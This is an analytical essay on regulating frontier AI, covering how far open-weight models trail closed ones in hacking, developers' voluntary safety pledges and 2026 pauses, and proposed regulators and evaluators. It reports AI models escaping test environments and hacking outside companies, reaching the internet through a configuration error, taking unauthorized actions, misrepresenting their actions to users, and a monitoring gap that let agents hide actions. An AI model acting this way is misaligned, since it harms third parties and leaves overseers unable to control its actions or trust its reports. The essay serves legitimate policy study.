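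Open-weight models seemed to be catching up with the frontier in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, put their lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against company networks. The open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, but only matched the older Opus 4.5 on the simulated networks.

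In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months, using its own index and the newer GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so this does not show that the gap had widened again. Both may also misjudge how models perform in practice. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, points out that the general comparisons use simple, standard tools rather than the coding software that developers train their models to work in.

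Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models come from China. The main publishers are Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. American companies also publish weights, but usually not those of their best models. OpenAI publishes gpt-oss and Google publishes Gemma, while Meta, once the best-known American publisher of open weights, sells access to its larger Muse Spark. Alibaba and Google are among the world's biggest technology companies, so a rule that favours open-weight developers does not necessarily favour small ones. The small firms with the most at stake are those that build products on open-weight models they did not have to train.

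### The check on closed developers

Open-weight models matter to competition mainly because of their price. UK AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek did not get as far. Any company with servers can host published weights, so hosts compete until the price approaches the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

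Open-weight models are the easiest alternative for many customers, so a rule that removed them would let closed developers charge more, as Salop and Scheffman's model implies. Andreessen Horowitz claimed in a 2024 op-ed that this was the real purpose of AI safety regulation, and predicted that the requirements would "kick in at the point when an open model becomes a competitive threat".

That prediction would come true under almost any rule based on capability, whatever the motive behind it. An open-weight model starts to take customers from Anthropic when it can do what Anthropic's models do, and it starts to pose frontier risks at about the same time. The timing of a rule is therefore weak evidence of motive.

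A strict American rule might also fail to protect the leading American developers. If it bound only domestic publishers, customers who wanted open weights would use Chinese models, as many already do, and that competition would still limit prices. To end it, Congress would have to restrict the hosting of Chinese models as well. China's government could also end that competition. According to Thorbecke in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, it has proposed export controls that could cut off the supply.

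Those who want stricter rules for open weights reply that nobody can undo a release, while a developer that keeps its weights closed too long loses some months of benefit and can still publish later. This is a good reason for caution when a model might be very dangerous, but the same reasoning applies to harmless models, so the argument also needs some estimate of how much harm the release makes possible.

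### What a release adds to existing tools

Researchers define the marginal risk of a release as the harm people could do with the model beyond what they could already do with search engines, other models and their own skills. A model that only offers abilities that are already cheap and widely available adds almost no marginal risk.

GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking that UK AISI had tested, but it could do little in hacking that Opus 4.6 could not already do. The main change was that people could now use this ability without a developer's supervision. Anthropic can ban a customer who uses Opus to attack a hospital, but nobody can ban a person who runs GLM-5.2 on their own hardware. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar point in his newsletter Import AI (2026) when he described a shrinking distance to "the lawless openly diffused frontier". Anthropic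 would benefit from restrictions on open-weight competitors, but UK AISI's measurements support his point.

Recent tests of open-weight models found few working safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but UK AISI's staff got past the refusals by asking again. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so this does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

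In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 per release. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. The result shows that a current open-weight model can do dangerous work cheaply. Measuring the added risk would also require knowing what a skilled attacker could have done for $1,000 without the model.

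The evidence on weapons is thinner. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that it was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model and added little, if anything, to what other open-weight models could do in biology. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and open-weight models have improved considerably since.

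*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a much larger trial, in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and 67 experts assessed them. The model's help came close to or reached the level of concern, most notably for radiological attacks, and the developer added safeguards before wider deployment. An open-weight developer with the same result could not rely on filters to fix the problem. But the participants only wrote plans, and many of the obstacles to an attack lie in carrying it out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls the whole field of evaluation methodologically immature.

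The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards. However, Tse and colleagues point out that one capable team can remove them and publish the result for everyone else. This has already happened with image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This material is the best-documented harm from open weights, and a frontier safety mandate would not address it because image generators fall far below the computing-power thresholds.

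### Rules that open-weight developers could meet

Legislators could base duties on what a model can do instead of on how its developer releases it. For example, a law could forbid releasing a product that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. A closed developer could comply by training the knowledge out of the model or by filtering requests, while an open-weight developer could only do the first. Tse and colleagues accept that open-weight models should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than closed ones. Because this view comes from a company that publishes its weights, it weakens the suspicion that only closed developers want such a distinction.

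The same framework would base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the most capable closed models, with the lightest checks for those well below them. This would spare most small developers from heavy testing. It could also be too lenient, because a model can trail the best closed models and still be the most dangerous one that nobody supervises. And if regulators compared each new model only with the last open-weight release, ten releases that each raised the danger by 5% would together raise it by 63%.

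Staged release keeps some of the benefits of caution without a ban. Z.ai first let selected security companies examine GLM-5.3, then offered access through its own servers, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Moonshot planned to leave up to 11 days between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights. The British and American institutes released their findings within a week of the launch, but the hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. A fixed 30-day wait would allow a fuller assessment, and the developer could sell access in the meantime. It would increase the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones from four months to five, unless closed models had to wait as well.

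Free, publicly funded testing would help open-weight developers more than closed ones. A developer has little revenue to pay evaluators when other companies host its model at close to cost. Running ten of UK AISI's simulated attacks with GLM-5.2 costs only about $460 in computing, but a trial with hundreds of participants and dozens of experts is expensive. Free testing would not make up for the delay that testing causes, and a developer might still have to spend heavily to fix the problems evaluators found.

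The law could also limit a developer's responsibility for what others do to its model. It might protect a developer that had tested how easily an attacker could remove the safeguards and had published the results, and hold liable anyone who removed the safeguards and redistributed the model. The Commission's rule would not shift responsibility in this way, because it treats a modifier as a provider only after they use a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. But victims might be unable to get compensation if the person who modified the model was anonymous or had no money.

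The Manhattan Institute would go further and use the leading developers' requests to create more competition. These developers want Congress to relax antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. The institute proposes that in return they publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. It admits that the range of suitable models may be narrow. The models would have to be good enough to win customers from Chinese models that trail the frontier by only a few months, and safe enough that nobody would need to withdraw them.

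## How developers behaved without a binding rule

Defenders of mandates claim that competition makes companies drop costly precautions, while Sacks argues that customers and lawsuits keep them careful. Developers' conduct offers a test of these claims because no American law on frontier models was in force before 2026, and California's, the first, does not require anyone to pause training or delay a release.

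### Pledges tied to what rivals do

Anthropic made the best-known promise of restraint. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels and set protections for each. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

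Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of the policy. It gave competition as one reason, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this passage, along with chief science officer Jared Kaplan's remark to Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that governments now put competitiveness and growth first, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, and Kaplan thought the old policy had fallen behind the technology.

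Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over them. In exchange, it promises to report regularly on its models' risks, with some outside review.

This is roughly what the defenders' theory predicts, and Anthropic itself cited competition as a reason. But the company gave up a promise about the future, which is easier to drop than a precaution already in place. A company that wanted more freedom for other reasons would also find it convenient to blame competitors.

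An earlier change had no obvious connection with competitors. In 2023 Anthropic promised that before it reached its third safety level, it would define the fourth, including the test results that would warn that a model was nearing it. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but had not published those warning signs. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports the company's reply that a 2024 revision had already changed how the levels worked. A company can therefore revise or abandon its own rules even when no rival forces it to.

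OpenAI made its safety policy depend on competitors' conduct before Anthropic did. Since April 2025, its Preparedness Framework, which sets safeguards against severe harm, has said that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the danger. The clause has a reasonable basis, since withholding a model protects people less when a similar one is available elsewhere. But it also means that the least careful developer can cause others to loosen their standards. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

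Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined a wider set of promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, using the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those zeros may reflect secrecy, since companies have good reasons not to describe their defences. The scores show that promises alone produce very uneven behaviour, but they don't show that competition is the cause.

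### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

The first pause of 2026 followed an accident in July. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then spent two weeks tightening security before it resumed reinforcement learning on models meant for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, on 3 September.

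Anthropic did not follow at once. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the sort of behaviour that might require such a pause. But Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations. Less than two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had paused some of its work after those incidents and had already resumed most of it. Outsiders' knowledge of these episodes depends heavily on what the companies choose to announce and when.

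In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

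During that pause, OpenAI cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model had misrepresented its actions to users more often than earlier versions did, and it had used outside tools without permission. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* adds that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further.

Anthropic's delay at the end of November is the only one of these decisions not prompted by an incident or a failed test. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company moved the start of initial training for its next model from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if safety work had not progressed enough by then. Anthropic had called unilateral commitments pointless in February, yet it slowed down on its own nine months later.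 The two positions are compatible if the company can tolerate a six-week delay but not an open-ended pause.

### What caution cost

Both companies say these decisions were expensive. OpenAI described its August security work as bringing "great cost and delays to frontier research". It said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. None of these statements gives a figure for lost revenue or customers. OpenAI also cited its cost as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A company that wants a rule for everyone has reason to stress its losses from acting alone.

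Competitors kept working after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 the day news of the cancellation broke. thezvi's *AI #196* noted that Google's Gemini Neon was also available by late November, but that OpenAI had by then released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. OpenAI therefore had newer models on the market within about two months of the cancellation. Some customers may have switched to Anthropic in between, but sales figures alone would not isolate the effect of OpenAI's caution, because customers also switch whenever a rival releases a better model.

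The six-week delay could matter more. Amodei calls it substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it if its competitors carried on at full speed. The evaluation organisation METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025. However, Anthropic is moving technical staff to safety and security work during the delay, and it may need some of that work anyway.

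Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, which suggests that investors did not expect a serious loss of business. But the company had been publicly traded for only 11 days, and its value had already dropped from about $2 trillion on the first day to about $1.3 trillion, so large swings were normal. Amodei's essay also proposed legislation that would slow down Anthropic's competitors. Investors may have bought shares because they thought the delay would cost Anthropic little or because they expected it to profit from the legislation.

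Comparing what Anthropic does alone with what it would accept as law gives better evidence about the competitive penalty. The company now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained model in research on later ones. The legislation Amodei outlines could require 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams (2026). A company that feared losing ground would wait briefly on its own and longer only if its rivals had to as well, but a company that wanted to slow down its followers might also propose a long compulsory wait. Anthropic has yet to show that it would accept one. Charlie Bullock of LawAI pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had backed, the October draft, contained none of the measures in the essay.

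The penalty may also differ between domestic and foreign competitors. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers, now six or seven months behind, would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. One way they learn is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. If American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese companies would wait six months longer for something to copy, and the gap might barely change. The estimate is a projection based on little direct evidence about distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data copiers collect by 90% or more. If that holds, Chinese companies already learn less from each release, and delaying one would slow them less.

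That argument also does little to reassure a company worried about Google, which can train a leading model without copying anyone. And it applies to delaying releases, not to pausing training. A developer that stops training falls behind every competitor that continues, including those in China, although ChinaTalk expects that moderate limits on American training would shrink the American lead without eliminating it.

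### Other reasons to be careful

OpenAI and Anthropic faced no legal order to stop, but they had several reasons for restraint besides concern about catastrophe.

| Decision | Length | Other pressures at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Its models had just hacked outside companies |
| OpenAI's September training pause | 11 days | A model had just reached the internet |
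| OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | No release; newer models by late November | Florida's attorney general was asking a court to block new models that lacked outside safety checks; the Senate was about to hold a hearing |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks | A recent stock market listing; a campaign for federal legislation |

OpenAI's two training pauses fit Sacks's account quite well, since hacking other companies invites lawsuits and angers customers. Buyers also dislike a model that lies about what it has done, so the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model that endangered other people if its customers liked it. Meta also disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, and Google reported in September that Gemini had broken into three, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay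 in training company's latest AI model*. Because the whole industry was under scrutiny, nobody can say what OpenAI would have done with less attention on it.

In early 2025, Anthropic was almost ready to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet when its safety staff warned that the model might help someone make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing out models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After nearly a week of tests, they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, as Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) recounts from Bloomberg's reporting. Amodei called the decision painful. The episode suggests that a developer can delay a release by a week even under pressure, but it doesn't show what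 Anthropic would have done if the tests had gone badly.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the two companies that talk most about safety. Outsiders have begun to check some of their claims. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

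### Does good practice spread?

In Amodei's "Race to the Top", competitors copy careful companies. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He sees a similar effect "sometimes" with customers and the media, and says it works best when the careful company is also in the lead.

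thezvi points out a weakness in the hiring evidence. Candidates who want to work at Anthropic know what its managers like to hear, so they may exaggerate how much a safety practice mattered to them. The companies they rejected would then copy something that few recruits really cared about. That could still be good for safety, but the effect would fade once those companies noticed. And Amodei is reporting on his own company's success, without giving any figures.

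The scaling policy is a voluntary practice that spread among developers, and it is the best example that outsiders can check. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024. GovAI notes that such frameworks later became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Legislators could write the practice into law partly because companies had shown it was feasible.

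Developers may have published safety policies largely because of government pressure, rather than to attract recruits and customers. The British government asked leading developers to publish their policies before the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and 16 companies promised to publish frameworks at the next summit, in Seoul. Meta and xAI published theirs only after making that promise. Developers also adopted the general form of these policies more widely than the strictest commitments. By early 2026, OpenAI's policy allowed for weaker safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system, and Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause.

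More recently, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators near-employee access, and OpenAI soon matched the commitment. thezvi praises both but says neither company has given evaluators all the access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. Competitors can quickly copy practices that are cheap or popular, but there is less evidence that they copy ones that expose their secrets or stop a profitable release.

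thezvi's deeper objection is that a company has to stay near the frontier to influence its rivals, and this pushes them to go faster as well. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. Nobody can observe what OpenAI and Google would have done if Anthropic had never existed, so the net effect remains a matter of judgement.

### Conduct under the first mandates

Companies sometimes published safety information late when no law required it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, several weeks before publishing its model card, which describes the model's tests and limits. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its card in August. SB 53 now requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Comparing such delays before and after the law took effect in January 2026 would directly test whether it changed anything, especially at companies that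 used to publish late.

Anthropic already published a great deal, but it wrote a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet SB 53's requirement for a published safety framework. California can penalise the company for breaking it. Anthropic also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls a voluntary framework. thezvi takes this as proof that the company will make one submission for the law and another "for real".

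A company can also have an innocent reason for keeping two documents. If every promise were enforceable, lawyers would remove the ambitious ones, and the public would learn less about what the company hopes to do. But the arrangement limits what the law can protect. SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge eight weeks after the law took effect.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Before the law took effect in 2026, such a dispute could have damaged only OpenAI's reputation. Now it could also lead to a fine, but OpenAI wrote the ambiguous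 sentence and can change it.

Outsiders can see even less of what has changed in Europe. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice send their frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, but the code requires them to publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office may know a lot that the public does not. It could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026, so companies faced no financial penalty for breaking them in the first year.

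## Institutions that limit capture: who sets the tests, who pays and who can appeal

The first American laws on frontier AI let each developer write the safety framework that the state then enforces. As a result, OpenAI has argued about the meaning of a sentence in its own framework. A stricter mandate would have someone other than the developer write the rules, and three designs are under discussion.

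In June 2026, Amodei proposed a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A month later, Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body under government supervision in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His model is FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American brokers and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Hassabis left many details open, and *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) suggests how to settle them.

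The third design is a market of private evaluators that the government licenses. Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), when Clark worked at OpenAI, before he co-founded Anthropic. Hadfield returns to the idea in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026).

| | Federal agency (Amodei) | Industry-funded body (Hassabis) | Licensed evaluators (Hadfield and Clark) |
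|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the tests | The government sets standards in four areas of risk | The body, at first in consultation with developers | The government sets the required outcomes, and evaluators devise the tests |
| Who runs them | The agency, or private organisations it authorises | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | The evaluator that the developer hires |
| Who pays | Not specified | Mostly the industry | The developer |
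| Who can block a release | The government | The body, once its review becomes compulsory | The evaluator, by refusing approval |
| Who hears appeals | Not specified | Not specified; in Thomas's version the board, then the supervising agency, then a federal court | Depends on the licensing law |

### A federal agency on the aviation model

Amodei's plan would require developers to have any model above a compute threshold tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government would consider the results and could block or reverse the release. By November, he also wanted the government to be able to stop training and internal use, according to Hot Air's summary of his second essay.

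No company would have a vote on the standards, but an industry can still capture an agency that depends on the industry's experts. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 Max. Boeing also persuaded the agency to leave new flight-control software out of the pilots' manual. That software pushed down the noses of two aircraft, which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency would find it even harder to hire its own experts. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, far more than Congress lets civil servants earn.

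An agency could also entrench the leading developers by working slowly. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes Sacks, who predicted in August that models would wait in a queue at "a DMV for AI" (DMVs are the state offices that issue driving licences). He was attacking the FINRA-style proposal, but the complaint applies at least as well to a government agency with a fixed budget.

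Capture can also happen through politics. Thomas points out that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so a developer on good terms with the White House might get quicker approval than its rivals. Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism. At a minimum, that would require written reasons for each decision and a fast appeal to a court.

### An industry-funded body under government supervision

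Hassabis's body would choose benchmarks, and a model that scored high enough would count as frontier. The 30-day review before release would become compulsory once the tests had proved reliable. The body would update the tests about every three months and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

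The Trump administration has considered something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* supports the idea, arguing that member fees could pay for evaluators and equipment without a yearly vote in Congress, and that the government would keep the final say on binding rules.

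The obvious risk is that developers would pay for the tests, help write the first versions and sit on the board. The steel industry exploited such a position in 1980 at the National Fire Protection Association, a private body whose electrical code many American governments adopt as law. The association was considering approving plastic conduit, a rival to the steel pipes that protect wiring. Steel interests recruited 230 people to join and vote, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to this conduct.

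FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and Thomas would keep an independent majority on the board of an AI equivalent. Developers would jointly elect their governors instead of each getting a seat, making it harder for one company to push through a rule that hurt its rivals. The supervising agency would set the coverage threshold, because that determines who pays and who votes. A levy on computing providers would fund the body, and they would pass the cost on to their customers, so no developer could threaten to withhold its share.

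One of Thomas's safeguards could backfire. A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent ones. If there were ten industry governors, any five could block a candidate they considered too strict.

Thomas also expects members to want strict enforcement, because each rule burdens some developers more than others. This may work when a test divides the members, but they would not disagree over one that was easy for all of them or hard only for newcomers. His remedy is to let the supervising agency demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the body's response is inadequate.

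The agency would also have to approve every rule, partly because American courts restrict Congress's power to delegate lawmaking to private bodies. The Cato Institute warns that Congress "cannot copy and paste FINRA" into AI, citing lawsuits over a similar authority for horse racing. Writing rules, investigating companies and punishing them may each raise a different constitutional problem.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, identify five questions that the proposals leave open:

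- **Independence:** how can the body stay independent of the companies that fund it?
- **National security:** how will it handle findings that are themselves dangerous secrets, and keep spies away from every developer's unreleased models?
- **Legitimacy:** why would allied governments, or Americans worried about jobs and privacy, trust it?
- **Access and talent:** will it have a guaranteed right to examine models, and people who know how?
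- **Measurement:** what can it certify when the science of testing is immature and models keep changing?

In one proposal, only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, while developers would pay for shared testing equipment. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations, perhaps pairing the research organisation RAND with a civil liberties group. Developers would commit to funding and access together for several years, so they could not quietly withdraw either. Because a test result soon goes out of date, certification would cover a developer's processes and monitoring instead of a single version of a model.

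This division removes the most direct conflict of interest, but it doesn't increase the number of experts. RAND has taken grants from Open Philanthropy, and critics object to ties to the same funder at METR, the evaluator now working inside Anthropic. In a field this small, almost any qualified institution will have some connection that a losing company can object to.

### Competing evaluators that the government licenses

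In Hadfield and Clark's design, the government sets a target outcome, such as a maximum acceptable rate of serious accidents. It licenses private evaluators that can show how they would achieve it, and every covered developer has to hire one. Evaluators compete to invent better and cheaper tests, and the government can revoke the licences of those that do poor work. Amodei would also accept authorised private organisations in place of government testers.

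Two California bills from 2025 included parts of the idea. SB 813, in its early form, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register makes bad auditors easier to identify, but a developer can still choose a lenient one.

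That choice is the main way to weaken capture, as Bullock's prediction about Anthropic's draft bill implies. Credit ratings provide some evidence. Until 1974, investors paid Standard & Poor's to rate corporate bonds, while bond issuers already paid its competitor Moody's. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's gave higher ratings on average, and that Standard & Poor's ratings rose to match once it began charging issuers too.

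The same market could entrench the leading developers if there were few good evaluators. Anthropic or Google could book most of the evaluators' time, and a smaller company would have to wait or pay more. The licensing rules would need to prohibit exclusive contracts and perhaps reserve some of that time for newcomers.

How evaluators are paid affects how carefully they test companies. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova and colleagues simulated companies and private evaluators that gradually copy whichever strategies do best. In one of the two government reward schemes they compared, an evaluator gets a bounty only when it catches a company behaving unsafely. Companies can respond by behaving safely under good evaluators and carelessly under poor ones. The good evaluators then catch nobody, so they earn no bounties and have no reason to keep investing in better tests.

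The second method, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, pays evaluators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. As a made-up example, suppose good tests cost an evaluator an extra $1 million a year, and the company it checks is careful only when the tests are good.

| | Good evaluator | Poor evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty of $3 million for each catch | Catches nobody and loses $1 million | Catches nobody and loses nothing |
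| $3 million, unless the government finds a missed danger | Earns $2 million | Earns $1.5 million on average if the government finds half of its failures |

In this example, the second method rewards good testing as long as the government discovers more than a third of the failures, so it still needs public officials who can check the evaluators' work. It would also stop rewarding good testing if every company were careful anyway, because a poor evaluator would then have no failures to miss. Bova and colleagues' results come from a model, and nobody has tried either payment method on AI evaluators.

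### How independent is METR?

Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. In October 2026 it gave six people from the non-profit METR office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Sacks had already written that METR was not independent because it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

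Critics make two claims about METR's funding. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, funds part of METR's work. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has since joined Anthropic, where his wife Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, is president. The writer Kevin Bass claims that Anthropic shares donated by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports Bass's claim without verifying it.

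METR says it takes no money from the AI companies it evaluates or from their employees, though the companies give it free use of their models for testing. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) lists the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts among METR's funders, along with organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk.

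Public records support part of the critics' case. Open Philanthropy's grants database shows that it funded the Alignment Research Center in 2022, when METR was still a team there, but not who funds METR now. Moskovitz says that his Anthropic shares are all in a foundation, and the head of Coefficient Giving says the shares did not go to his organisation. The latest tax filing of Moskovitz's Good Ventures Foundation lists its private holdings only by general category, so it neither confirms nor rules out a stake in Anthropic.

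Anthropic's 2021 announcement of its first major investment round names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor and Moskovitz as one of the others, although Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) states that Moskovitz led the round. The announcement also lists Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as an investor. He co-founded Schmidt Sciences, one of METR's named funders. The announcement does not show whether he still owns shares in Anthropic.

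The personal ties are easier to establish because METR disclosed them. It wrote that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026) quotes this passage in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. None of this shows that anyone changed a finding. But the legal scholar James Kwak has argued that financial regulators came to share bankers' views partly because they moved in the same social circles. He calls this cultural capture, and refusing a company's money does not prevent it.

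METR's defence against capture consists of its funding policy, its disclosures and its published reports. It has published unflattering findings about OpenAI, but OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor, so these findings are weak evidence that METR would be equally hard on Anthropic.

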